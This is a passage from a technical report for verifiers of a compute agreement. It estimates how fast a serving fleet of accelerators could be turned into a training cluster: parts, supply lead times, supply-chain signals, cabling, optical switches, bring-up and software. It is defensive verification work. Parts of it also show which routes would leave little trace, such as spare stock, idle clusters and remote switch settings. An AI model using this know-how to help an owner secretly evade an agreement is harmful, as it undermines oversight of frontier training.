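These times cover only the gradients and assume that all other traffic stays inside a pod. A slow network would delay training more in a fleet of separate eight-accelerator servers. Wang and colleagues modelled the training of a one-trillion-parameter model at different network speeds. Going from 100 to 400 gigabits per GPU improved the time per step by 35.9 per cent when eight GPUs shared fast links, but by only 8.0 per cent when 256 did.

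DeepSeek's 10,000-GPU cluster shows that eight-GPU servers can work with roughly one network port each. It had two zones of about 600 servers, and each zone had an 800-port fat-tree network. DeepSeek joined the zones by a limited connection to avoid the price of a third layer, and *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* reports that jobs using every server still ran efficiently. However, the cluster's A100s are slower than H100s, so they need less data per second.

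An assessor who looks only for an order of 2,560 switches could therefore miss a conversion that uses 320. The smaller number is the safer threshold, at least for fleets with large pods.

### Training with few new parts or none

Two developments could let a fleet contribute to training without a new network.

The first is low-communication training. Some published methods let each pod work alone for many steps before the pods combine their results, while others compress what the pods exchange. Scher and Thiergart estimate that each approach can reduce traffic about 100-fold, and both together perhaps 10,000-fold. With both, the requirement in the Llama example falls from 131 GB per second to about 13 MB per second for each pod. One 10-gigabit connection could carry nearly 100 times as much, so the front-end network of almost any serving fleet would be fast enough.

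The evidence behind this estimate is thin. The experiments in which pods worked alone used models with at most 7 billion parameters, and in one of them the results got worse when the pods worked alone for longer. The compression result comes from fine-tuning, which adjusts an already trained model, and Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that multiplying the two factors is imprecise. But their sources date from 2024 or earlier, and the methods may well have improved since. For a fleet with no back-end network, an assessor should treat the parts list as what efficient, conventional training requires, because slower or less reliable training may need none of those parts.

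The second is reinforcement learning, which consists largely of inference. Scher and Thiergart warn that updating the parameters could become a small fraction of the computation in training. A limit on the network would then do little to slow training. If inference made up seven-eighths of a run, for example, the owner could leave 28,672 of the reference fleet's accelerators as they are and connect only the remaining 4,096 for training. Connecting them would take 320 switches and 24,576 transceivers, the same as the thinnest network in the table. An owner with a training cluster elsewhere would not need even those. Reinforcement learning normally begins with a model that has already gone through ordinary training. An owner who has such a model could improve it this way, but one who wants to train a larger model from the beginning would still need the network.

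### How long the parts take to arrive

A few companies make most of this equipment. *AI Cluster Networking, Explained* (Sean, 2026) lists Nvidia, Broadcom, Arista, Cisco and Celestica as makers of switches or the chips inside them. Nvidia also makes the network cards in DeepSeek's servers. Innolight, a Chinese company, is the largest maker of transceivers, and Chinese companies together supply 66 per cent of the world market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft lobbies against potential ban on Chinese optical networking gear*. Their main American competitors are Coherent and Lumentum.

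All of these parts were in short supply in 2026. *IT infrastructure shortages are real and lasting. Here's how to cope* (Desmond, 2026) reported shortages of every kind of data-centre equipment, with no prospect of relief within the year. Switch supply was improving somewhat by August. Arista said it had secured its memory chips for 2026 and could now build up capacity for circuit boards and optics within 12 months, according to Network World's *Arista hits first $3B quarter as AI networking demand continues* (2026). Arista's chief executive still expected the industry's shortages to last until 2028. Fierce Network's *Ciena's optical orders soar* (2025) mentions supply constraints at Corning, a leading fibre maker.

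Transceivers are in the shortest supply because the lasers inside them are scarce. Lumentum, which makes these lasers, has sold all its optoelectronic products through early 2029, according to an interview with its chief executive summarised in Asianet Newsable's *LITE, COHR, AAOI, POET Rise Overnight*. UDN's *AI光通訊缺貨看不到盡頭 Lumentum產能訂滿至2029年初* adds that the company will be unable to meet about 70 per cent of demand for some products until the end of 2027. New laser capacity takes three to five years to build. Large buyers have also reserved much of the existing capacity. Nvidia invested $2 billion each in Lumentum and Coherent, and TrendForce reported that Nvidia's reservations had pushed laser lead times beyond 2027. *From 800G to 1.6T*, by the American transceiver maker AOI, refers to supply agreements that run 18 to 24 months ahead.

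The shortage doesn't mean that the owner of one fleet would have to wait until 2029. It concerns tens of millions of transceivers, and the reference fleet needs at most 196,608. That is 0.3 per cent of the shipments that TrendForce predicted for 2026, or a little more than one day's worth. AOI alone expects to make over 500,000 fast modules a month by the end of the year. A supplier could fill the order in a few weeks by making other customers wait, and a government could tell it to do so. China has an advantage because many of the makers are Chinese, although Quinn notes that they depend on Western companies for some components.

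An owner might not need to buy anything. Large operators keep spare transceivers and cables because these parts fail regularly. A company with 500,000 accelerators on three-layer networks has up to three million transceivers in use. Assuming it keeps spares for 2 per cent of them, it has up to 60,000 in stock, more than twice what the thinnest network requires.

Old training clusters are a larger source. An agreement that forbids frontier training would leave some of these clusters idle, along with their switches, cards and transceivers. The owner could move the equipment to a serving fleet within weeks if the cards fit the servers and the transceivers work with the switches. Fibre is harder to reuse because its lengths suit the old building. Because the agreement would free parts that a conversion needs, an assessor should find out what happened to them.

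No maker appears to publish a delivery time for an order of this kind, so the following waits are estimates:

| Where the parts come from | Likely wait |
|---|---|
| The same site or a nearby warehouse | Days |
| An idle training cluster | Days to weeks |
| Deliveries due under an existing contract | Weeks to months |
| A new order that a government puts first | Weeks to a few months |
| A new order on ordinary commercial terms | A year or more |

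Getting the missing parts can take anywhere from days to more than a year, so this could easily be the longest step in a conversion or take almost no time. An assessor without an inventory of the owner's spare and idle equipment should assume that the owner already has the parts.

### What suppliers, customs and licences would reveal

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking AI chips through the supply chain instead of searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips. This works less well for conversions, because the owner already has the accelerators, probably with the verifier's knowledge, and buys only network parts. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes fast communication between accelerators as important for verification, which suggests that a verifier should track the network parts too.

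Suppliers have the best information. They know who ordered what, where it went and often how the customer plans to connect it, since makers and customers have to test transceivers and switches together. But they have no reason to share this with a foreign government unless an agreement obliges them to. A verifier could ask for reports on orders of back-end switches, fast network cards and transceivers above a certain quantity. The threshold would have to be low, since 25,000 transceivers may be enough for a conversion.

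Customs data is easier to obtain but shows less. It can show that a country imported more transceivers, but seldom which data hall they went to. When an American owner buys from Innolight, the import record is hard to pick out among those for millions of similar modules. A Chinese owner who buys from the same company may leave no import record, because the finished modules never cross a border. The modules contain imported components, but the makers buy these in bulk for all their customers, so the records for them seldom point to one buyer.

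Export licences help only if they cover the parts a converting owner needs to buy. US controls concentrate on advanced AI chips, which the owner already has. A licence requirement for back-end switches or fast transceivers would create a record of the buyer and the intended use, though only for exports. In 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, was drafting a rule that Quinn describes as a ban on authorising new Chinese transceiver models for import. That rule wouldn't help here, because an authorisation applies to a type of device and doesn't record who buys it.

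Ordinary business can explain almost any of these orders. Operators replace failed parts, move to faster networks and connect servers for mixture-of-experts models, as the previous section described. In August 2026 the expected FCC rule gave American buyers another reason to order, and Schuman (2026), in *With FCC ban on new Chinese-made optical transceivers for DCs likely*, suggested that it might be time to stock up. A company that did so would have a stock of transceivers for reasons unrelated to training, but could still use them in a conversion later.

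Comparing network orders with accelerator orders reveals more than looking at either alone. A company building a new three-layer training cluster buys up to six transceivers for each new accelerator, while a company converting an inference fleet buys transceivers, cards and switches without the accelerators. An upgrade to a faster network looks the same as a conversion at first, but it leaves the owner with a similar quantity of old equipment, which an inspector can ask to see. An order for 196,608 transceivers would stand out if it came from a company with one serving fleet, but a cloud company that buys millions a year could spread it over routine deliveries.

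Supply-chain signs of a conversion can appear months before anyone installs a switch, earlier than any other evidence. They are too ambiguous to justify an accusation, but an unexplained order is a good reason to inspect the hall where the parts went. If the owner uses parts from its own stock, there is no order to notice, and the first sign would be equipment moving between sites.

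## Installing the network and rewiring the halls

Once the missing parts are on site, workers have to install them by hand in a hall full of running servers, which is harder than installing them in a new building. *RNG* (2026), which presents a new data-centre network design, attributes the cost and difficulty of cabling mainly to the number of connectors, the length of the cables and how much of the work crews can do before the racks arrive. Cabling done after that is slower and riskier, and in a serving fleet all the server racks are already in place.

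### The order of the work

Engineers start by surveying the hall and drawing up a cabling plan, which gives every switch a position and every fibre a route and a length. Large operators use software for much of this. In September, @Scale (2026), a conference series for engineers of very large systems, published an account of Planogram, a program that chooses a row and rack position for each item within limits on space and power.

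The plan depends on accurate records, but *Physical Deployability Matters*, by the Google engineers Mogul and Wilkes (2023), reports that these are often incomplete or wrong. If a rack is not where the records place it, the next one may not fit, and mistakes cost far more to correct once installation has begun. The paper also finds that a network is much easier to install if it closely resembles an earlier one, which helps an owner who has built a training cluster before. No operator appears to publish how long this step takes. One to three weeks is a reasonable assumption for an experienced owner, and most of that time can pass before physical work begins in the hall.

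Next, the switch racks need power and cooling. The full network for the reference fleet fills about 128 racks and draws 4.7 megawatts. If the hall has enough spare power and cooling, connecting the racks might take one or two weeks, though this is again an assumption. Many halls feed each rack from two separate supplies, so electricians can work on one while the servers run on the other.

Workers then mount the switches. If each switch takes two people half an hour, all 2,560 take 2,560 worker-hours, or less than three days for 100 workers on ten-hour shifts. An owner can save some of that time by ordering racks with the switches and internal cables already installed. Google sometimes joins and cables two racks before delivery, although Mogul and Wilkes note that double-wide racks don't always fit through the doors.

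Adding network cards is the only installation step that normally requires turning a server off. The reference fleet has 4,096 servers if each holds eight accelerators. If two people need an hour to open a server, insert the cards and close it, a hundred workers would finish in about eight days. They would have 50 servers open at any moment, just over 1 per cent of the fleet. Each server is also out of service while operators move its users elsewhere and restart it, but the fleet would still lose only a few per cent of its capacity.

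Pulling the fibre is usually the longest step. Workers lay it in trays above the racks, and each tray holds a few thousand fibres at most (Zhang, Niranjan Mysore and colleagues, 2019, *Understanding Lifecycle Management Complexity of Datacenter Topologies*). The reference fleet has 32,768 links between its leaf switches and the layer above. With two fibres per link, one for each direction, these links would fill about 22 trays at an assumed 3,000 fibres each. Some transceivers use eight fibres per link, which would need four times as many trays. Google leaves enough tray space for several generations of cable, but a hall designed only for serving may need new trays first.

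A fleet spread over several buildings also needs fibre between them. An August post by @Scale (2026) describes the fibre work for "GPU tents" that hold 19,008 GPUs each. The reference fleet would fill almost two of them. The installers pulled the fibre in unbroken lengths, partly because there were too many cables to fit the usual enclosures that protect splices.

Finally, workers inspect and clean each connector, plug it in and label both ends. ICT Today (2026), a trade magazine for cabling engineers, warns that at 400 or 800 gigabits per second a dusty connector or a kinked cord can weaken the signal so much that a whole set of servers receives too little data. Thin fibre with a heavy connector on the end can also break when workers pull it through a narrow opening. Careful work takes minutes per link, but it leaves fewer faulty links to find during testing.

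| Step | Can the fleet keep serving? | Time for 100 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Survey and cabling plan | Yes | 1 to 3 weeks, whatever the crew |
| Power and cooling | Usually | 1 to 2 weeks with spare capacity |
| Mounting switches | Yes | About 3 days |
| Adding network cards | Yes, except for a few per cent | About 8 days |
| Fibre and connectors | Yes | 8 to 49 days |

All these times are estimates. Some steps can overlap because electricians, server technicians and fibre crews work in different places. The owner can therefore keep serving users until the network is almost ready, and lose little revenue.

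### How long the cabling takes

The range of 8 to 49 days for the fibre comes from a simple formula:

days = links × minutes per link ÷ (60 × workers × hours per shift)

For the reference fleet's 98,304 links, with ten minutes per link and 100 workers on ten-hour shifts:

98,304 × 10 ÷ (60 × 100 × 10) ≈ 16 days

The minutes include everything a worker does for one link, from laying the fibre to labelling both ends. The number of links depends on the network the owner chooses:

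| Network for the reference fleet | Links | 5 minutes per link | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed, 64-port switches | 98,304 | 8 days | 16 days | 49 days |
| Full speed, 256-port switches | 65,536 | 5 days | 11 days | 33 days |
| One card per eight accelerators, 64-port switches | 12,288 | 1 day | 2 days | 6 days |

With the thinnest network, cabling may no longer be the longest step. Workers still have to open all 4,096 servers, and even if fitting one card takes half as long as fitting eight, the same crew would need four days.

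The best public evidence on the speed of cabling comes from Rosenberger OSI, a German company that cabled seven AI data centres in six European cities. It used active optical cables, which have transceivers permanently attached at both ends, so workers don't have to fit and clean them separately. According to Magazine Industry USA's *Cabling projects support AI infrastructure in hyperscale data centres*, each site needed between 2,500 and 10,200 cables and had to be cabled within ten days. Meeting that limit at the largest site required installing an average of at least 1,020 cables a day.

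That rate can't be converted directly into minutes per link, because the number of installers is unknown. Two technicians and a project manager supervised each site, but they can hardly have done all the work, since three people on ten-hour shifts would have had less than two minutes per cable. Ten installers would have had about six minutes per cable, 20 about 12 minutes and 50 about half an hour, so all three values in the table are possible. Scaling up the whole site is safer. One crew like the one at the largest site would need at most 96 days to install the reference fleet's full network, and ten such crews would need about ten days.

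Mogul and Wilkes illustrate how quickly small delays accumulate by calculating that an extra five minutes on each of 10,000 items adds about a week. Their example is not a measurement, and it implies a crew of about 12 working ten-hour shifts. On the reference fleet's full network, an extra five minutes per link would add eight days for a crew of 100.

Whole projects take longer than the cabling alone. *Middle East NeoCloud*, a case study by the fibre maker Corning, describes a cloud provider that deployed more than 2,500 GPUs in about three months from the start of design. The provider deployed less than a tenth as many GPUs as the reference fleet has, but the three months also included installing them.

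An assessor who wants the earliest plausible date should use five minutes per link. Ten minutes is a reasonable middle value for a crew working in a crowded hall, and 30 minutes is reasonable if the owner has to add trays or prepare fibre ends on site.

### Ready-made bundles and larger crews

Suppliers can do much of the cabling work in a factory. They cut the fibres to length, fit and test the connectors, and bundle all the fibres that run between the same two groups of racks. Mogul and Wilkes cite an earlier Google paper, which reported that such bundles saved almost 40 per cent of the cost and avoided weeks of delay. According to ICT Today, suppliers can also label and colour-code the bundles before delivery so that technicians can quickly see where each one goes.

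A fat-tree suits this method because its connections follow a regular pattern. Zhang and colleagues compared two networks for 131,072 servers. A layered network in the same family as the fat-tree needed 74 kinds of cable bundle, while one with randomly connected switches needed 1,577, although it had the same capacity and fewer switches. An owner in a hurry would probably accept the extra switches to simplify the cabling.

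Larger connectors also save time. CommScope's *Driving Faster Deployments in AI Data Centers* (2026) advertises a 96-fibre connector, which needs one-twelfth as many connections between racks as eight-fibre connectors do. The full network has 65,536 links between switches, each with eight fibres, so about 5,500 of the 96-fibre cables could carry them all. If each cable took an hour to lay and connect, 100 workers would need five or six days, compared with 11 days for separate links at ten minutes each. This assumes that the switch racks arrive with their internal cables installed.

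The owner has to wait for these savings, because the supplier can't cut the fibre until the survey has produced exact lengths. Ordering bundles months ahead saves labour during the conversion, but an owner who decides at short notice may find it faster to use standard lengths and accept untidy loops of spare fibre.

More workers help only while they have room to work. Mogul and Wilkes count the number of people who can work on a rack at once among the limits that designers have to consider. In the reference fleet, a rack of 20 switches has 1,280 ports, each of which needs a connector. Suppose that a link takes ten minutes of work, five at each end, and that two people fit at a rack. On ten-hour shifts, the time per rack is:

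1,280 × 5 ÷ (60 × 2 × 10) ≈ 5.3 days

About 300 workers would be enough to reach this limit, with 256 at the switch racks and the rest at the servers. Adding more people to the same shift would not speed up the work, but a second shift could cut the time to less than three days. Crowding could slow the work with far fewer than 300 workers, because people in narrow aisles get in each other's way and may dislodge cables that carry users' traffic.

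Finding 300 people should not be difficult for a large company or a state. SemiAnalysis' *The Wild Wild West of Lego Datacenters* reports that a site in Abilene, Texas, needed over 9,000 workers at its peak and that the developer, Crusoe, raised wages by 30 per cent to attract them. But those workers were building a whole site, and skilled fibre technicians are scarcer. According to Data Center Post, more than 60 per cent of them are approaching retirement. Factory-made cables also ease this shortage, since plugging in a finished cable takes less skill than fitting a connector to bare fibre.

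### Patch panels and fibre already in place

Most published research on rewiring covers networks that keep carrying users' traffic during the work. Google designed its networks for this kind of rewiring by using patch panels, which are boards of sockets where long fibres end. Fibre bundles from the servers and from the upper switches connect to the front of the panels, and short cables called jumpers join them at the back. Technicians can change the network by moving jumpers in one part of the building, without pulling any long fibre.

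*Minimal Rewiring* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google adds equipment to such a network. Operators first divert traffic from some of the links. Technicians then move the jumpers, software checks the new connections for errors, and the operators restore traffic before starting on the next group. Moving the jumpers takes the most labour and causes the most mistakes. Google used to divide the work into four stages to keep about three-quarters of the network's capacity available, and keeping 90 per cent available would have taken at least ten stages.

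Zhao and colleagues wrote a program that finds a new layout with as few changes to the old one as possible. In one realistic example, Google's earlier method would have moved all 28,056 links in four stages to add a single block of servers. The program reduced this to 6,063 links in two stages. Across 4,500 simulated expansions, the average number of stages fell from four to 1.29.

Zhang and colleagues likewise identify manual rewiring as by far the slowest part of each stage. Teams can work on several racks of patch panels in parallel, so the total time depends on how long one rack takes. Their example is a network for 131,072 servers that has to keep 90 per cent of its capacity. Technicians rewire it in six stages, moving an average of 832 links per rack of panels in each stage. If each jumper takes two minutes, one technician would need about 28 hours per rack for each stage.

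Two differences make a conversion faster than these studies of expansions suggest. The owner can build the back-end network beside the front-end network, so users' traffic never depends on the links under construction. An owner who is about to stop serving can also rewire everything in one stage. However, a fleet with no back-end network may lack the long fibres that Google's technicians had in place before they began, and the software that showed them which jumper to move next.

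If the fibre is already there, the work takes days instead of weeks. Suppose a throttled fleet still has all its cards, switches and long fibres, and its owner has removed only the jumpers between the leaves and the layer above. Replacing 32,768 jumpers at two minutes each would take 100 workers about a day.

Old fibre can have the same effect in a fleet that appears to have no back-end network. Google seldom removes old cables from a running network, because workers might pull the wrong cable or damage the ones next to it. If other operators do the same, a hall that once trained models may still have usable fibre in its trays after the switches are gone. An assessor should therefore count fibre as part of the network until someone has taken it out of the building.

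### Optical circuit switches

An optical circuit switch does the job of a patch panel without anyone moving cables by hand. Tiny mirrors direct the light from each incoming fibre into an outgoing fibre. Google's model has 136 inputs and 136 outputs, and software can tilt the mirrors to connect any input to any output. Urata, Liu and colleagues (2022) write in *Mission Apollo* that, to the best of their knowledge, Google's installation was the first large-scale use of these switches in data-centre networks.

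*Jupiter Evolving* (Poutievski, Mashayekhi and colleagues, 2022) compares ten months of rewiring in Google networks with optical circuit switches to earlier rewiring in networks with patch panels. With optical switches, the median job was 9.6 times faster and the average job 3.3 times faster, but slow jobs, at the 90th percentile, were only 2.4 times faster. The mirrors in the optical switches move quickly, so planning, safety checks and tests account for more of the remaining time. Switching to a new layout takes on the order of an hour.

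Optical circuit switches could cut the time needed to rewire a throttled fleet from days to hours. If every pod already has a fibre connection to the switches, and only the switches' mirror settings keep the pods apart, a software command can join them. An assessor should then treat the separation as a setting that someone can change remotely, even though it looks like missing cables on a network plan.

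Google's experience shows that some manual work may remain. It has converted existing networks from fat-trees to a design that links groups of servers directly through the optical switches, without the top layer of ordinary switches. Poutievski and colleagues say that software can make this change. A year later, Mogul and Wilkes report that technicians also had to disconnect fibres from the top layer and attach others in their place, which took several hours per rack across many racks. The accounts can both be true if software changed the connections inside the optical switches while technicians reused the sockets that the top layer no longer needed.

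Technicians can sometimes change a network's layout by hand without new equipment. *On the Design of Physical Topology in OCS-based Clusters* (2024) proposes a better wiring pattern for clusters that already use optical circuit switches. To convert an existing cluster, technicians keep all the switches but unplug and swap the two receiving fibres of a pair of links, repeating this throughout the cluster.

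Even with optical circuit switches, the servers need network cards, and each link needs transceivers and fibre all the way to the switch. Poutievski and colleagues report that staff have to work at the front of the switches whenever Google adds a block of servers, installs more optical switches or repairs a bad fibre. Google speeds up expansion by reserving space and power for future blocks and laying fibre to the empty spots in advance. A new block can then join the network soon after delivery, once staff have plugged it in.

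Optical circuit switches also cannot do the whole job of ordinary switches, which read the address on each packet of data and can send successive packets to different places. An optical circuit switch connects one fibre to one other until software moves its mirrors. They let Google remove its top layer of ordinary switches, but it kept the layers below, so a fleet without leaf switches would still have to install them.

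How long the hands-on work takes therefore depends on what the hall already contains. The estimates below assume the full network with 64-port switches, ten minutes for each new link, and a crew of 100 that does the tasks one after another. They leave out the survey, the power work and the testing.

| What the hall already contains | What workers still have to do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, joined through optical circuit switches | Nothing, apart from a software change | Hours |
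| Everything except the jumpers at the patch panels | Fit the jumpers | 1 to 2 days |
| Long fibre only | Mount switches, add cards and connect them to the fibre | About 2 weeks |
| No part of a back-end network | Mount switches, add cards, lay and connect all the fibre | About 4 weeks |

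## Testing the network and changing the software

Once the cables are installed, the accelerators can reach one another, but they usually can't train a large model yet. In a serving fleet, a faulty server disables one pod while the others keep answering requests. Synchronous training makes all the pods wait for one another, so one broken card can stop the whole cluster and one slow link can slow it down. The owner therefore has to find nearly all the serious faults before a long run can make progress. The serving software also has to be replaced.

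### Bringing up the network

Engineers call this stage bring-up. The most detailed public account is *From bare metal to a 70B model*, by the AI company Imbue. In 2024 it set up 4,088 H100s in 511 servers, with 320 switches and over 12,000 connections. The cluster had an eighth as many accelerators as the reference fleet, but its network also had three layers.

The work starts with drivers and firmware, the software built into network cards, switches and transceivers. Versions have to match across the cluster. Imbue found that upgrading only half the cluster could disrupt the program that managed the whole network. A missing driver is easy to overlook because data still gets through, only more slowly. *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) reports that without the software that lets accelerators exchange data directly with their network cards, each accelerator sends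 80 gigabits per second over a 400-gigabit link instead of 391.

Next, engineers check that every cable matches the plan. Each switch can identify the device at the other end of a cable, and software compares the results with the plan. If 1 per cent of the reference fleet's 98,304 links are in the wrong socket, 100 workers spending ten minutes on each can correct them in less than two hours. A mistake in the plan itself takes far longer to fix. Imbue's plan had the top layer of switches wrong, which left eight unconnected networks, and workers had to rewire it. In the reference fleet, redoing all 32,768 links to the top layer would take the same crew five or six days.

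A correctly cabled network can still have the wrong settings. *Towards Easy and Realistic Network Infrastructure Testing for Large-scale Machine Learning* (2025) describes how Meta traced slow training to switches that used different rules for scheduling data. Meta needed the manufacturer's help to fix the problem, which a test before training could have found.

A correctly plugged cable can still lose data or "flap", meaning the link keeps dropping out and coming back. Imbue saw these faults only when the links were busy. Once about 10 per cent of the network had problems, the feature that steers data around bad links stopped working reliably. Technicians cleaned and reseated the connectors, while engineers switched off transceivers that needed replacing. Imbue then wrote a program to push as much data as possible through every port at once. Most ports reached over 97 per cent of their capacity,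 but some switches crashed temporarily. If 10 per cent of the reference fleet's links each need ten minutes of work, one round of repairs takes 100 workers a little over a day and a half. Several rounds may be necessary.

After testing single links, engineers test collective communication, in which a whole group of accelerators exchanges data at once, as in an all-reduce. They begin with small groups and compare the speed with what the hardware should achieve. *Healthy by design* (2026), by Akesson and Volta of the cloud company Crusoe, explains how the company finds the faulty server when a test between two servers fails. It pairs the first server with a third and repeats the test. Some faults take longer to appear. Imbue's test for random stalls could run for 12 to 24 hours before it found one.

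These tests miss some faults. According to *Guard* (2026), the communication software can send data around a weak link, so a server can pass the test but still be slower than the others in a real training run.

### Burn-in, repairs and the first training runs

Burn-in means running the hardware at full load long enough that weak parts fail before the real work begins. Patel and Nishball recommend three to four weeks in the factory for a new cluster, then two to three days on site. RDP's *Burn-In and Validation for GPU Clusters*, a vendor's guide and a weaker source, recommends three to seven days on site.

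A converted fleet should need less testing than a new one, because its accelerators have already served users for months and the weakest have probably failed. But the new cards, switches and transceivers still need testing, and training puts more strain on the old parts than serving did. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that the heavy load of training can expose defects that factory tests miss. Some of Imbue's servers had voltage problems only when the accelerators, network cards, processors and disks were all at full load.

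The conversion can also cause new faults inside the servers. Imbue had to reseat internal cables in about a quarter of its servers, presumably because people working on the accelerators had knocked them loose. Adding network cards to the reference fleet requires technicians to open all 4,096 servers. If a quarter of them need the same repair and each repair takes two people an hour, a crew of 100 will spend about two days on it.

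Replacing broken hardware takes longer. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) assumes three to five days per repair in its simulations and suggests this may be too short for parts in high demand. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience that 2 to 5 per cent of its hardware failed each month, often in ways that only the manufacturer could repair. But an owner doesn't have to wait for these repairs. Imbue advises having 10 to 20 per cent more machines than a run needs, and the reference fleet could leave out a tenth of its accelerators and still train on about 29,500.

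The last test before scaling up is a small training run with a known result. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) describes comparing the output of such a run with values calculated in advance. A difference reveals silent data corruption, in which a chip produces wrong numbers without reporting an error.

Engineers then repeat the run on more and more accelerators, because some problems appear only at full size. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 504 Nvidia B200s in 63 servers. Tests on two to four servers went well, but when 60 servers started together, loading the data took over eight hours because they were sending the storage system many small, scattered requests. After engineers reorganised the files and adjusted the storage, loading took less than eight minutes. Going from 1,024 accelerators to 32,768 means five doublings, so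 if each takes one to three days of testing and repair, the scale-up lasts 5 to 15 days.

### How quickly real clusters became reliable

Imbue gives few durations for individual steps, but it says it built its infrastructure and trained a 70-billion-parameter model on it within "a few months". About 10 per cent of the servers failed to start at first, mostly because of physical faults. As a rule of thumb, Imbue expects about 3 per cent of machines in clusters with the newest hardware to break every week, although a few bad ones cause many of the failures. During the first months, its engineers often knew that a group of machines contained a bad one but not which one. To find it, they would divide 48 machines into six groups of eight, then into eight groups of six, and look for the machine that was in a failing group both times.

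Later reports describe similar problems. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on an openly published language model, says both clusters used to train the model needed a burn-in period, during which engineers found badly seated cables and servers listed in the wrong order. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster of thousands of GPUs whose daily hardware failure rate fell from 2 to 0.1 per cent as engineers dealt with recurring faults, but does not say how long this took.

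Microsoft Research's *SIGMA* (2025) gives the best month-by-month record, covering about 2,000 accelerators of a new type. The longest run of a large job without a failure rose from 24 hours in March 2025 to 80 hours by July. The average time to restart a failed job fell from two and a half hours to about ten minutes, with most of the improvement in the first month. The share of accelerator time in effective use rose from 12 to 94 per cent, although the first figure may be low partly because the platform had only started in March and had few jobs. The owner of a serving fleet already knows its accelerators better, so four months is probably too long an estimate for an experienced team, but more realistic for one that is new to training.

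### Why 32,768 accelerators are harder to stabilise than 1,000

Suppose that each accelerator fails independently and at a constant rate, and that any failure stops the run. With N accelerators:

time between interruptions = average time between failures of one accelerator ÷ N

A cluster 32 times as large therefore stops 32 times as often. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, give a measured rate from Meta. A job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. At that rate, the reference fleet's 4,096 servers would have:

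4,096 × 2.3 / 1,000 ≈ 9.4 interruptions a day, or one every 2.5 hours

At the same rate, 1,000 accelerators in 125 servers would stop once every three and a half days. Other clusters give different rates, and the last two columns show what each would mean at the two sizes:

| Cluster | Time between interruptions | At 1,000 accelerators | At 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 504 B200s (*From Detection to Recovery*) | 3.2 days | 1.6 days | 1.2 hours |
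| 512 H100s, well run (Patel and Nishball) | 7 days | 3.6 days | 2.6 hours |
| 16,384 H100s, training Llama 3 (*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026)) | 3.1 hours | 2.1 days | 1.5 hours |
| About 32,000 GPUs (Salpekar and colleagues) | 2.6 hours | 3.5 days | 2.5 hours |
| 100,000 GPUs (Salpekar and colleagues) | 18 minutes | 1.3 days | 55 minutes |

Stopping every hour or two is tolerable if the cluster restarts quickly. Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs spent 95 to 97 per cent of its time on useful training, so it lost only about five to eight minutes to each interruption.

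A new cluster fails more often than these. If BlueLM's early rate of 2 per cent a day means that 2 per cent of the servers failed each day, the reference fleet would have 82 failures a day, or one every 18 minutes. If a restart took half an hour, training would make almost no progress. A cluster of 1,000 accelerators with equally unreliable servers would fail about every ten hours and lose roughly 5 per cent of its time to restarts, plus any unsaved work. Its owner could start training at once and repair faults along the way. The reference fleet's owner would first have to cut the failure rate about ninefold to match Meta's. Assuming the rate halved every week, that would take about three weeks.

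The network alone could cause many of the early failures. *MCCL* (2026) repeats an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first failure within half an hour even if each link between a card and a switch lasted five years on average. The reference fleet has 32,768 such links, so at that rate one would fail about every 80 minutes. In Meta's established cluster, switches and cables caused only 5.3 per cent of interruptions, while the accelerators' memory caused the most, at 22.9 per cent. An owner with good serving records may already know which accelerators have unreliable memory.

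Failures aren't independent, and their rate isn't constant. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the occasions when operators left a server out of a job. Meta traced 37 interruptions caused by wrong numbers to only seven servers, though finding the cause took from several hours to several days. Removing a few bad machines can therefore stabilise a cluster faster than the calculation suggests. But *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* cites a cluster of 16,000 A100s whose failure rate varied sevenfold over time. Failures also may not rise in proportion to the number of GPUs. Akesson and Volta quote figures from *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) in which the time between failures was eight hours at 1,024 GPUs and 1.8 hours at 16,384, so a cluster 16 times as large failed only about four times as often.

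Better software can make up for unreliable hardware. At 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues found that a restart took up to ten of the 18 minutes between failures, which left 44 per cent of the time for training. They changed the software to split the GPUs into several large groups, each with its own copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its group restarts and the others continue. This raised useful training time to 80 per cent. An assessor should therefore not dismiss a cluster for being unstable, or for being inefficient like Colossus 1.

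### Replacing the serving software

Serving needs two main pieces of software. A router assigns each request to a pod, and a serving engine inside the pod runs the model. If one engine crashes, the router sends requests elsewhere until it restarts. Training needs four different pieces:

- A job scheduler reserves all the servers for a run at the same moment. On Lablup's cluster, a job for 60 servers could not start with 59.
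- A training framework divides the model among the accelerators and carries out each training step.
- A data pipeline gives each copy of the model its own share of the text, fast enough that no accelerator has to wait.
- Checkpoint storage keeps saved copies of the partly trained model, so that a run can continue from the last one after a failure.

Settings that suit a small cluster may not suit a large one. Lablup's cluster saved a checkpoint about every 2.2 hours for most of its training, and loading one after a failure took a median of 31 minutes. On average, a failure wastes half the time between checkpoints plus the loading time, or about 98 minutes in this case. If the reference fleet used the same settings and stopped every 2.5 hours, it would waste nearly two-thirds of its time. Its owner would need to save checkpoints much more often and load them much faster.

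Installing the software is quick. Operators usually package it in containers, ready-made bundles that run the same way on every server. AMD's *Bare-metal installation* recommends using AMD's container and warns that building the full training software from source can take several hours. Patel and Nishball estimate that a customer needs one to two days to install a common scheduler. Nvidia's instructions for running training benchmarks let users prepare the dataset on any machine, even one without a GPU, so an owner can do this before the conversion. Some fleets don't need a new installation. CoreWeave, a cloud company, says its scheduler already moves GPUs between training and inference on the same cluster as demand changes, though it doesn't say how large those training jobs are.

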